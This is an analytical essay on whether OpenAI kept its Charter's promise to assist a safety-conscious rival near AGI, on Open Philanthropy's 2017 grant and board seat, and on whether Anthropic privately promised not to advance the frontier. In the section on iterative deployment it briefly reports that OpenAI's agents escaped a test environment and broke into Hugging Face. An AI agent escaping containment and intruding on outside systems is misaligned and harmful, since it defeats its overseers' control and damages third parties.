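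In the same post, Altman promised to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change," but he did not say whether the new principles replaced the Charter or whether the clause still applied. In June, OpenAI (2026) wrote in its public policy agenda that the five new principles guide its work. OpenAI has not openly withdrawn the Charter's firm promise, but the new principles omit it, so the company can cite whichever document suits it.

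Altman could have defended a withdrawal on principle. According to Euronews, he wrote on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the solution is for nobody to have the ring. Putting all of OpenAI's help behind one leading project would come close to giving that project the ring. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman write that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". In 2018 OpenAI had seen late-stage competition as the danger. There are decent arguments for both views, but OpenAI has not explained how the newer one fits with the promise.

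The question stopped being hypothetical in September 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, which relays an Axios report, quotes him as adding, "For me personally, I do think we're there." If he is right, OpenAI got there first and no rival can now trigger the clause. Otherwise, OpenAI has to ask whether a careful rival might build AGI within two years. In October, Hassabis forecast that AGI was two to three years away, which is near the Charter's example threshold.

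OpenAI's own plans point to a similar date. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and said in September that it had already reached its earlier goal of an "automated research intern". An automated researcher is not necessarily AGI in the Charter's sense, since AI research is only one kind of valuable work, but it could considerably shorten the remaining time to AGI by speeding up the building of its successors. A lab that expects to have an automated researcher within eighteen months should at least consider whether its closest rivals will have one too.

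The Charter requires a project to be safety-conscious, not to have solved safety. If solving safety were the test, no project could pass it when help would be most useful. This weakens one reply OpenAI could make, that no rival is safe enough to deserve its help. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did write in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* also quotes Jacob Coxon, who was leaving Anthropic, as saying of OpenAI and Anthropic that "Neither company is acting responsibly."

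OpenAI has not clearly broken the clause. No careful rival was both close to AGI and ahead of OpenAI before 2026, and it is debatable whether one is now. But OpenAI has failed to say how it would decide whether the clause applies. It could have done so, because when money was at stake, it agreed on ways to judge whether AGI had arrived. Willison traces a separate agreement under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once that happened. The two companies reportedly defined AGI in 2023 as a system able to generate about $100 billion in profit, and in October 2025 they agreed that an independent expert panel would check any declaration. They dropped the arrangement in April 2026.

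### Iterative release and the need for capital

OpenAI has two main defences of its conduct since 2018. The first is iterative deployment: Altman argues that society has to contend with each level of AI capability in turn, and that nobody can prepare for it without experiencing it. This argument has some merit. Most legislators took little interest in language models before ChatGPT, and a lab that kept its systems secret until they were very powerful would have left everyone less prepared.

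But iterative deployment is an argument for releasing what a lab has already built, not for building the next system quickly. People also need time between releases to learn from them, and rivals who hurry to match each release shorten that time. The policy also does not cover models that OpenAI keeps to itself. In September 2026 OpenAI said that an unreleased model stronger than Astra had proved one of mathematics' most famous open problems. That summer its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so the harm came before any release. Altman has since conceded part of the point. According to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he said that the labs' older safety frameworks had focused on deploying finished models, and that OpenAI now writes a safety case before major training runs. He also said, in effect,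 that pacing does not mean stopping, though OpenAI did pause some training that year.

The second defence is that AGI costs more than donors will give. In its 2025 letter to the attorney general, OpenAI said its founders had known they would need a lot of money and had at first expected to raise it through donations. The figures support this defence. Musk's $38 million and Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant in 2017 together equal about 0.5 per cent of what Microsoft had invested by 2024. OpenAI had also said in the Charter that it expected to need "substantial resources".

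This shows that OpenAI needed investors to stay at the frontier, but not that it had to stay there. To support the second claim, OpenAI relies on the Charter's sentence about being on the cutting edge, which the same letter quotes. A smaller non-profit could have studied other companies' models or worked on policy. OpenAI judged in 2018 that this would not be enough. It may have been right, but it had a stake in the answer.

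The money has also made the promise much harder to keep. In 2019 OpenAI could tell a few investors with capped returns that the Charter might cost them everything. By the time of the Musk trial, OpenAI was worth $852 billion and preparing to sell shares to the public, and its investors' returns were no longer capped. If its directors decided that a rival was close to AGI and deserved their help, they would have to tell those investors that OpenAI would stop competing.

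## Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI in March 2017, when OpenAI was fifteen months old and still purely a charity. Open Philanthropy hoped to influence the lab through a seat on its board. It could not count on a promise to stop competing, because OpenAI had not yet written the Charter that contains that promise.

### Terms, reasons and conflicts

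Open Philanthropy (2017) agreed to pay OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee the lab's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research.

Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from OpenAI's use of the money. It wanted to be close to a lab that was trying to build transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did), was advancing the field, and employed some of the field's best researchers. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. It argued that such labs would affect how well people could do safety research, how seriously others took that research, and what policies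 people considered once powerful AI seemed near.

Open Philanthropy also explained why the grant was so much larger than its other AI grants. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. That forecast has held up very well. Open Philanthropy added that it disliked providing too much of any organisation's budget, and that OpenAI had other large donors.

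Open Philanthropy's stated reservations were mostly about openness. It thought OpenAI's original aim of distributing AI broadly might be dangerous if some breakthroughs needed to stay secret. By 2017 it knew of no clear remaining disagreement with OpenAI, though it expected some to arise. It did not discuss whether its money might bring dangerous AI closer, which later became the main complaint about the grant. It wrote that general support for OpenAI would probably be beneficial even without the partnership.

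The published terms did not require OpenAI to remain a non-profit, to limit its research or to spend any of the money on safety. OpenAI had first asked Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this broader grant in response.

Karnofsky also had close personal ties to the lab. He shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who were both OpenAI researchers and technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. He was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, whom he later married. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties when it announced the grant. It also wrote that it had relied largely on its technical advisers to judge which labs mattered most. It did not say which advisers, but at least two of its technical advisers worked for OpenAI. Open Philanthropy said it had also consulted safety organisations and other AI labs but did not name them, so readers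 cannot tell how much the decision depended on people with no stake in OpenAI.

### How much of OpenAI's spending the grant covered

Critics who call the grant large often start from a report that OpenAI spent $7.9 million, a quarter of its expenses, on cloud computing in 2017. That implies total spending of about $32 million, so the grant's $10 million a year would have paid for nearly a third of it.

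OpenAI spent $28.7 million in 2017, according to ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a compilation of the non-profit's tax returns. OpenAI's *Form 990* for that year lists almost all of this as programme spending. One year's instalment therefore equalled 35 per cent of OpenAI's expenses in 2017, a more exact figure than the estimate and slightly higher.

The estimate does not hold for the later years. OpenAI spent $51.5 million in 2018, so that year's $10 million instalment equalled only 19 per cent of its spending. In 2019 OpenAI moved its main work into its new for-profit arm, and the non-profit's expenses fell to $3.3 million. The lab as a whole almost certainly spent more in 2019 than in 2018, which would put the third instalment below 19 per cent.

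The formula for a donation's effect converts these figures into days of OpenAI's spending. The last column of the table is calculated as if OpenAI spent as much in 2019 as in 2018. If it spent more, the true figure is lower.

| Share that other funders would have supplied | 2017 | 2018 | All three years, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 127 days | 71 days | 269 days |
| Half | 64 days | 35 days | 134 days |
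| Three quarters | 32 days | 18 days | 67 days |
| Nine tenths | 13 days | 7 days | 27 days |

The frontier probably moved less, because OpenAI was not clearly in the lead. In January 2018 Musk told his co-founders that OpenAI was on a path to "certain failure relative to Google", according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), a list of trial exhibits. Much of the money also went to work with little connection to today's chatbots. OpenAI's 2018 return, reproduced in Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, listed achievements including a dexterous robot hand and a system that played the video game Dota 2.

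But a lab that trails can still help the leader. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Tesla, wrote in reply to Musk's message that OpenAI might be making things worse if it kept publishing its research but could not seriously compete with Google. Google, he wrote, could easily copy any advance and use it at scale. If Karpathy was right, OpenAI's donors were partly paying for Google's research, and the table does not account for that.

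### What OpenAI would have done without the money

Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, has defended it in an online discussion. He sees effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without it. He thinks OpenAI would most likely have raised money and created its for-profit arm sooner, because its cash would have run out earlier, though the original donors might have given more instead. He doubts that the grant accelerated AI at all and hopes that it slowed it down.

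He is plainly right that OpenAI would have started without the grant, since it had already spent $11.2 million in 2016, and few careful critics dispute this. They argue that with less money, OpenAI might have grown more slowly or accepted worse terms from investors, and the accounts give this argument some support.

OpenAI received much less than the $1 billion in pledges it announced at its launch. The contributions in ProPublica's figures for 2016 to 2019 add up to about $131 million. Open Philanthropy's $30 million, which looked trivial beside the pledges, equals nearly a quarter of that total. Together with the $38 million that Musk gave, it equals about half.

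Musk, who had usually given $5 million a quarter, also stopped paying within six months of Open Philanthropy's grant. In August 2017, according to The Verge, his money manager told him that he had held off on the latest payment, and Musk told him to keep holding off. In September, Musk wrote to his co-founders that he would not fund OpenAI again until they had firmly committed to stay.

OpenAI ended 2017 with net assets of $7.1 million. If it had received $10 million less that year and changed nothing else, it would have been about $2.9 million in deficit. It would have had to spend less or find another funder that autumn, while its founders were fighting over control.

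That fight was about a planned for-profit company. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that Musk wanted to control the company and the other founders objected. With less cash, the other founders might have given in to him, or found a different investor and set up the company in 2018. The founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever hoped at the time to raise well over $100 million. If Open Philanthropy's money helped OpenAI put off creating the company until 2019, it may have slowed the lab down, as Moskovitz hopes. But the 2017 talks ended because of the dispute over Musk's control, which the grant did not cause.

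In its 2018 return, OpenAI reported that an unnamed donor had pledged $20 million in 2017 and paid it in 2018. The donor's identity could help settle how replaceable Open Philanthropy's grant was. The sum matches the last two years of that grant, which may have been paid early. If so, Open Philanthropy covered 39 per cent of OpenAI's spending in 2018. If the pledge came from someone else, OpenAI could still attract large gifts while Musk was holding back, and the grant was easier to replace.

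Another participant in the discussion with Moskovitz objected that weeks of spending are the wrong measure for a research lab, because its results depend partly on luck. He compared OpenAI to someone drawing balls from an urn at $1 million each, each with perhaps a 1 per cent chance of being a breakthrough. The roughly $100 million that OpenAI received from everyone else by 2019 would buy 100 draws, giving a 63 per cent chance of at least one breakthrough (1 − 0.99^100). Adding Open Philanthropy's $30 million would raise that chance to 73 per cent.

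The price and the odds in this example are invented, but the objection is reasonable. If OpenAI needed one impressive result before Microsoft would invest, extra money could have decided whether it became a leading lab, not just when. Moskovitz replied that he had sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI research company, and watched it raise money on a good story and modest milestones. OpenAI had famous founders and excellent researchers, so it could probably have done the same. But it would have negotiated from a weaker position than it held in 2019, after announcing GPT-2.

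A fair guess is that other funders would have supplied more than half of the money but not all of it. On that guess, the grant added the equivalent of a few weeks to four months of OpenAI's spending.

### Hoffman's objection

The blogger Benjamin Ross Hoffman (not the investor Reid Hoffman) criticised the grant almost immediately. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, he argued that OpenAI made an arms race with DeepMind more likely. He thought DeepMind had been far enough ahead to take time to check its work, but a close competitor would give both labs a reason to hurry. Publishing OpenAI's results would, in his view, also help less careful groups catch up. He also complained that Karnofsky would now spend much of the time he had for AI safety on OpenAI.

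Readers replied that Google Brain, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were doing similar research, so OpenAI could not have started a two-lab race. One of them argued that DeepMind had done far more to provoke competition, especially in Asia, when its program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. The readers were right about 2017, but Hoffman's warning looks better after ChatGPT, which set off the kind of rush he feared. He had thought it more likely, though, that neither lab was working on anything relevant to superintelligence. In that case, he expected OpenAI to do harm mainly by diverting money, attention and talent from groups working on the long-term problem.

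Most of these objections are to OpenAI's existence, which preceded the grant. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, addressed the grant itself. Others had called the seat cheap because $30 million was only 3 per cent of the billion dollars pledged. Hoffman thought the low price was the problem. If the money meant little to OpenAI, it must have wanted something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's endorsement. He worried less about people who already knew the field than about donors who would arrive a year later and take the grant as proof that OpenAI was good for safety.

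A commenter pointed out that pledged money is not the same as money received, so $30 million might matter a good deal to OpenAI. The tax filings show that she was right. Hoffman replied that if the sum was large for OpenAI, then Open Philanthropy was substantially scaling up an organisation that made AI more dangerous, which was worse.

Hoffman's two objections leave out a possibility. Open Philanthropy could accept that it was helping OpenAI grow and still think the board seat justified the grant, if Karnofsky could do more to make the lab safer than the money did to speed it up.

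### What Karnofsky did with the seat

The seat gave Karnofsky one vote on a board that had eight voting members in 2018. The return for that year lists an average of three hours a week for his board work. OpenAI gave the same figure for the other outside directors, so it is probably a rough estimate.

Saying that Open Philanthropy bought a board seat is also slightly misleading. OpenAI's answers in the 2018 return, in Siviq's copy, indicate that nobody outside the board could appoint directors or had to approve the board's decisions. Open Philanthropy therefore seems to have had no right to choose a successor when Karnofsky left the board, and no veto while he was on it.

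The filings list him as an unpaid director in every year from 2017 to 2021, so he stayed for at least some months after the three-year grant ended. While he was a director, OpenAI adopted the Charter, created its for-profit arm, received its first $1 billion investment from Microsoft and released GPT-3. He may have influenced any of these decisions, but no public account credits him with changing one.

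The best evidence that Karnofsky tried to keep OpenAI a non-profit comes from the Musk trial. According to The Verge, Shivon Zilis, an aide to Musk, emailed him in September 2017 that Altman had mentioned Karnofsky was "irked by the move to for-profit" and had potentially offered a larger sum if OpenAI stayed a non-profit. OpenAI stayed one for another eighteen months. But this is Zilis's account of what Altman said about Karnofsky, and the quarrel with Musk is enough to explain why the for-profit plan stalled. Karnofsky was still on the board when OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019.

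Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife had helped start Anthropic, where he now works. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, joined the board the same year. Some observers think Karnofsky recommended her, though neither he nor OpenAI appears to have confirmed it.

Toner was one of the four directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023. If she owed her place to Karnofsky, the dismissal was the most important decision the grant contributed to. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, writes that the directors accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with them, and that a staff revolt brought him back. Toner then left the board, and by the 2024 filing Adam D'Angelo was the only one of the four still on it. Olson writes that the new board is putting more pressure on the company to produce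 returns for investors.

### How the people involved judge it now

Moskovitz says only that Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. He adds, fairly, that a director's influence is hard to demonstrate on any board. One participant in the same discussion recalled an Open Philanthropy employee saying that the board seat had led to good changes she couldn't describe because of confidentiality agreements. Outsiders can't check her claim, so it is weak evidence.

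Karnofsky gave his own view in Patel's podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, published in January 2023. He accepted that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare and is, on its own, bad. But he thought OpenAI had also set useful precedents and cared more about the risks than the company that would probably have existed in its place. He judged the grant separately from whether OpenAI was good for the world, because Open Philanthropy had also gained a part in the lab's early decisions, though he named none of them. The transcript of his verdict is garbled, but he apparently meant that the grant was one of Open Philanthropy's better ones, "not one of the worse ones."

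Patel published the interview five weeks after the launch of ChatGPT and ten months before the board tried and failed to remove Altman. Later critics have cited both events in arguing against the grant. They say that any company that stood to make so much money would predictably put profit before safety, and that a board unable to remove its chief executive had little power. Some add that Karnofsky's presence made OpenAI look more responsible than it was. One critic calculated that $30 million could have funded an organisation the size of MIRI for about a decade, and called for outsiders to re-examine every major decision involving Karnofsky or Christiano.

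These critics are too confident that Open Philanthropy should have known better. In the days after the dismissal, prediction markets gave Altman a real chance of staying out. If he had, many of the same people would probably have called the seat a bargain. The critics have a better case against the terms of the grant. Open Philanthropy knew in 2017 that OpenAI might become extraordinarily important, yet the published terms gave it no lasting claim to the seat it had paid for. One of the more sympathetic critics thinks this was the real mistake and that the original price was reasonable.

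Defenders of the grant have also relied on a weak example. One wrote that the grant had already proved worthwhile, citing OpenAI's July 2023 promise to spend a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then on alignment over four years. But Karnofsky had left the board two years earlier, nobody has publicly traced the promise to him or Toner, and OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for the work in 2024.

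Open Philanthropy had planned to answer some of these questions itself. It said in 2017 that it would review the grant informally each year and in more depth at the end of the term. It would ask whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities", and whether OpenAI was a significant force for reducing the risks of AI. It does not appear to have published any of these reviews. It also does not seem to have made OpenAI a second grant, which some people read as a sign of disappointment. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI no longer needed $10 million a year from a charity, because by 2020 it had $1 billion from Microsoft.

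## Anthropic: did it promise not to push the frontier?

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic seems never to have published a promise to stay behind the frontier. But two people who discussed the company's plans with Dario Amodei, one of them an early investor, understood that it would not release a model much better than its rivals' best. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as better than its competitors' models. Critics accused the company of breaking a promise, but its defenders doubted that it had made one.

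### What Anthropic published

Anthropic came closest to a written promise in an essay on AI safety that it published on 8 March 2023. It defined capabilities research as work that makes AI systems generally better at any sort of task, including work that makes them more efficient. It said it generally did not publish such work "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress."

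This is a clear statement against acceleration, but it covers only what Anthropic publishes. A lab can keep its methods secret and still push the frontier by selling the model it built with them. Secrecy also helps a company that doesn't want rivals to copy it, so Anthropic probably gave up little by adopting the policy.

The policy also left a large gap by putting methods for making models more helpful and honest into a separate category, "alignment capabilities". Anthropic acknowledged that these methods are often economically valuable. One of them is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. RLHF can make a model safer, but it also helps turn a raw language model into a chatbot that people will pay for. Anthropic argued that RLHF was real safety research because later safety methods built on it. That may be true, but a lab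 can publish this kind of work and speed up its rivals' products without breaking its rule.

Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude for ten months to a year, until March 2023, is much better evidence of restraint. In the essay, Anthropic mentioned the decision just after saying that it aimed to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities". Amodei later gave a more specific reason. According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), he said on a podcast in February 2026 that Anthropic had feared starting an arms race, and that waiting had been "very commercially expensive".

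He is probably right about the cost, since ChatGPT soon showed how much attention the first good chatbot could win. If releasing Claude in the summer of 2022 had set off the same rush, the commercial race would have begun a few months earlier. A commenter on *Anthropic's core views on AI safety* argued that most start-ups would have hurried to market and that Anthropic deserved credit for holding back.

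Another commenter replied that word of Claude's abilities had reached OpenAI's employees. He thought there was about a 30% chance that OpenAI developed ChatGPT largely because somebody had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. This is only a guess, but it points to a real weakness in building a model and keeping it private. A rival who learns that something is possible has a good reason to try it, and may not need to know how the first lab did it.

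Anthropic did not say in the essay that it would hold back later models too. It wrote that the gap between Claude and the public state of the art was now "smaller", which one reader took to mean that Claude was still slightly ahead. If so, the lead was brief, because OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month. Anthropic also warned that "excessive caution" could leave the most safety-conscious researchers working only on systems far behind the frontier, and called the choice a "balancing act".

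In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the essay, Matuschak found it unpersuasive because it did not discuss anyone's incentives. He wrote that the founders, funders and employees would all face "enormous net incentives to accelerate", so a claim that they would not accelerate needed a long justification. He was right that the essay lacked one. Anthropic said that its concerns about speed shaped its governance, hiring and partnerships, but it did not explain how these concerns would outweigh the need for money.

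The essay did say that Anthropic planned to make a different promise, not to develop models above a certain level of capability unless it could meet safety standards. Anthropic published this commitment in September 2023 as its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which included a pledge to pause if safeguards fell behind. The policy bases Anthropic's decisions on how dangerous a model is, whatever its rivals have released. A commenter in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a LessWrong discussion from June 2024, quoted a passage from the policy stating that other companies' dangerous models do not make it acceptable for Anthropic to release one. Anthropic must therefore hold back a dangerous model even if a rival already sells its equal, but it may release a model it judges safe even if that model leads the field. This rule is coherent, and in some cases stricter than a promise to stay behind the frontier,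 but it does not require Anthropic to stay behind.

Amodei's interviews from these years sound more like a policy on the frontier. On a Future of Life Institute podcast, he said that Anthropic shouldn't be "racing ahead" or building models "way bigger" than other organisations' models. He said it should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic had not caused the big acceleration of the previous winter, but that "once the ecosystem had changed", it had done a lot of things to "stay on the frontier". A listener could reasonably conclude that Anthropic meant to keep up without leading. But Amodei was giving his opinion of what the company should do, and he did not say that it had committed to it.

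### What people heard in private

The best-known private account is Moskovitz's. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, Amodei gave him the impression that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch." Moskovitz wrote this in an online comment that has since disappeared, though another forum user says he read it.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer known for his early interest in scaling language models, gave a more detailed account in March 2024. He said he had talked with Amodei at some length in late October 2022 and understood that Anthropic would invest heavily in building models at or beyond the frontier so that it could do safety research on them. In his account, it would sell access only to "second-best models", waiting for another company to release something better before catching up, so that it could stay relevant without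 contributing to a race.

Gwern's version explicitly separates building from releasing, a distinction that Moskovitz's short phrase only implies. Under his version, Anthropic could push the frontier internally as long as it did not sell the result. It was doing this with the first Claude when the two men spoke. Amodei had reportedly taken a similar position at OpenAI. The journalist Karen Hao has written that he wanted OpenAI to scale up its language models as fast as possible, but not to release them immediately.

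The two accounts are not fully independent. Gwern said he came forward because Moskovitz had already done so. By then he had read other people's versions of the policy, and the conversation he was recalling was 17 months old. But he had no obvious reason to invent his account, and he gave details beyond the phrase people quote from Moskovitz. He also pointed out that Anthropic's first two public models fitted the policy, since Claude 2 was substantially weaker than GPT-4.

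A third account is second-hand. Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, wrote in late 2025 that Nishad Singh had come away with the same impression as Moskovitz. Singh was an executive at FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange that had invested in Anthropic. Samin also wrote that Anthropic's leaders had made the promise to many others, including possible recruits. He did not quote these people, so readers cannot tell whether they heard a promise or a description of current plans.

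Statements by Anthropic's staff are vaguer and describe what the company wanted. An employee reportedly said in early 2023 that it wanted to be near the front of the pack, but not at the very front. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works there, said that it wished to avoid "making things worse (advancing capabilities, race dynamics, etc)". According to the Effective Altruism Forum post that quotes him, this was Anthropic's "vibe around 2022", but never a hard public commitment.

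Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who joined Anthropic in 2023, remembers the period differently. He wrote that when he tried to understand the company's strategy before joining, he never got the impression that it would refuse to advance the state of the art. The strategy seemed "more amorphous than that". He later added, in the discussion under *Anthropic AI made the right call*, that he had talked regularly to senior staff and had heard of the supposed promise only once before Claude 3, from someone outside Anthropic who had heard it from someone else outside the company.

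Another participant replied that a different Anthropic employee had confidently told him the idea was widespread in 2022, and privately sent Hubinger the employee's words. Hubinger said the participant had described those words inaccurately. He agreed that people at Anthropic had talked about thinking carefully before each release, but said it had always been extremely clear to him that these were "not commitments, just general thoughts about strategy". His account makes it unlikely that Anthropic announced a firm policy to everyone it dealt with. It is much weaker evidence about what Amodei told an investor in private, since Hubinger did not claim to have heard that conversation.

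### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic gave other investors a much more aggressive account of its plans. In a pitch that leaked in 2023, it proposed to build models far beyond any that existed. It also predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Anthropic presumably meant to be one of those companies, since it made the prediction while asking for money.

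Under *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4*, a LessWrong post from the day of the launch, one commenter argued that if Amodei told investors he hoped for an insurmountable lead and told Moskovitz he would avoid any meaningful lead, he must have lied to one or the other. Another commenter replied that start-ups routinely oversell themselves to venture capitalists. The first thought this went far beyond normal exaggeration, perhaps far enough to count as fraud.

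Gwern did not think the two statements had to conflict. The pitch was about which companies *train* the best models, and a lab can train the best model without selling it. He imagined a stable market in which another company sold the best model, Anthropic sold the second best, and nobody else dared to spend $10 billion to become third. A newcomer would know that the two leaders could cut their prices or release improvements they had held back. He compared this to Intel and AMD's long dominance of processors. Another commenter suggested that "anyone" might have meant new entrants and not OpenAI, which is a strained reading of the word.

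Sceptics doubted that investors would have given Anthropic billions of dollars after being told it would never sell a product substantially better than its main competitor's. Gwern replied that OpenAI had raised tens of billions on stranger terms. It had told investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", and its Charter allowed it to stop competing altogether. Gwern's reply is a good answer to the claim that no company could raise money with such a promise. But OpenAI put its unusual terms in writing, and no public evidence shows that Anthropic told the readers of its pitch about any limit on releases.

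One commenter proposed estimating the cost of such a limit by asking how much less money Anthropic would raise if it released its equivalent of GPT-5 a certain number of months after OpenAI did. If it would raise only slightly less, the promise would have been easy to keep, and breaking it would be hard to excuse. But if nearly all customers and investors go to the leader, a lab that waits for others to go first may soon be unable to afford frontier research, and Anthropic could not have kept the promise for long while following the rest of its plan.

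### Claude 3 Opus

On 4 March 2024, Anthropic announced Claude 3, a family of three models, of which Opus was the largest. Anthropic claimed that Opus outperformed its peers on most of the common tests of AI systems and was "leading the frontier of general intelligence". It also made a new argument about speed, that being at the frontier of AI development was "the most effective way to steer its trajectory towards positive societal outcomes". Both statements startled people who believed that Anthropic had promised not to push the frontier.

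The scores gave less support for a lead than the announcement suggested. Anthropic had mostly compared Opus with the original GPT-4, which was then a year old, although OpenAI had released an improved version, GPT-4 Turbo, the previous November. According to the LessWrong post, GPT-4 Turbo did better than Opus on every test for which both models had published scores. Anthropic admitted in a footnote that engineers had reported higher scores for GPT-4 Turbo after optimising its prompts. That optimisation may have made the comparison somewhat unfair to Opus.

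Opus did so well on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, that the post's author thought it probably beat every version of GPT-4, though nobody had yet published a GPT-4 Turbo score. Elsewhere it came a close second to GPT-4 Turbo. One commenter tested the models on 267 of the New York Times' Connections puzzles, in which players sort words into groups. GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0, Opus 27.3, and the next best model, Mistral Large, 17.7. Early voters on a public site that compares chatbots preferred Opus to the first versions of GPT-4 but not to GPT-4 Turbo.

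Even so, the launch gave OpenAI a competitor of roughly equal quality. Willison (2024), in *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic*, called it "a really big deal" because no other model had consistently beaten GPT-4's scores in the year since its release. Opus cost more than GPT-4 Turbo, at $15 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $75 per million of output, compared with $10 and $30.

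Opus was therefore a borderline case of pushing the frontier when it launched, and on most tasks it probably did not push it. Anthropic's defenders said so at the time. Critics answered that either Anthropic's advertising of Opus as better than its rivals was misleading, or the company had done what people understood it had promised not to do.

Some participants thought the advertising should not count. One argued that marketing departments exaggerate and that a company's leaders and researchers often disagree with what its marketers write. Another participant replied that outsiders could hardly hold Anthropic to anything if they could not use its public statements as evidence. He thought that people who want to enforce a promise must object no later than when the company publicly claims to have done what it promised not to do.

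Anthropic's leaders soon greatly weakened the marketing defence. In May 2024 Daniela Amodei, the company's president, told a technology conference that Claude 3 Opus was "the most capable and powerful AI model available anywhere in the world", Quartz reported. A co-founder who knew the company's strategy as well as anyone, she can't have been repeating a slogan that its leaders rejected. In the weeks after the launch, one of the critics on LessWrong also moved somewhat towards the view that Opus had meaningfully advanced the frontier, though he did not know how many others had done the same.

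### A broken promise or a misunderstanding

Samin makes the fullest case that Anthropic broke a promise. He argues that its leaders let early investors and recruits believe it would not push the frontier, and attracted money and talent partly as a result. He says they then released Claude 3 and a series of later models that by Anthropic's own account did push it, without acknowledging any change of policy. He reports that some of the people who heard the assurances now think that Amodei defected on them. Samin writes that if circumstances had changed, Anthropic should at least have said so.

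Hubinger thinks the affair was "an honest miscommunication coupled to a game of telephone". This is a good explanation of how the rumour spread. "We try to think carefully about releases" could easily become "we will never release the best model" after three or four retellings. Many people who were angry in March 2024 had never spoken to anyone senior at Anthropic.

It does not explain the two main accounts, though, because Moskovitz and Gwern both say they spoke to Amodei himself. Each would have to have misunderstood him within a single conversation, and in much the same way. When two well-informed listeners make the same mistake, the speaker has probably said something that invites it, though both men may have wanted to hear reassurance. One critic, who had talked to more of the people involved, offered to bet that Hubinger was wrong. The critic had also privately asked Hubinger to find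 out from Anthropic's leaders what they had promised, but Hubinger had not been interested at the time.

A commenter who joined the argument late found it incredible that anybody had believed the promise. He wrote that almost no commercial research company could keep such a commitment once it had hundreds of staff and billions of dollars of investment, and that people should have known this. Somebody else concluded that Anthropic had therefore probably never made the promise, which does not follow, because people often make promises that they later find too hard to keep. In 2022, before ChatGPT, this one would also have looked much easier to keep. OpenAI had published an even more demanding promise in its Charter, and serious people had believed that one too.

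A more generous reading is that Amodei promised to stay at the frontier rather than behind it. Most of his public statements fit this reading. He spoke of staying "on the frontier" and "reasonably close" to the state of the art, and Moskovitz understood the promise to be about not "meaningfully" advancing it. A commenter on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the stronger model Anthropic released in June 2024, thought the company could sincerely believe it was keeping such a promise. Each release improved only slightly on the best public model, and none was a leap like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

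Under this reading, Claude 3 Opus did not break the promise, because it arrived a year after the model it most clearly beat. However, the reading would make the promise very weak. A lab that takes the lead by a small step every few months can advance the frontier a long way in two years without ever taking a step it considers meaningful. The reading also doesn't fit Gwern's account, in which Anthropic would wait for somebody else to release a better model first. Another commenter said that Anthropic should get no credit for a private definition of "meaningfully" unless it explained that definition.

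The evidence best fits the view that Anthropic changed its plan. One participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested that Anthropic had intended to stay at the frontier without pushing it much, but abandoned the idea in late 2022 or early 2023, as competition grew after ChatGPT. Gwern's conversation took place about a month before ChatGPT's release, and the leaked pitch dates from the months after it. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's behaviour had changed once the ecosystem had. If so, he probably described his intentions honestly in 2022, his listeners took them for a lasting commitment, and nobody told them when the intentions changed.

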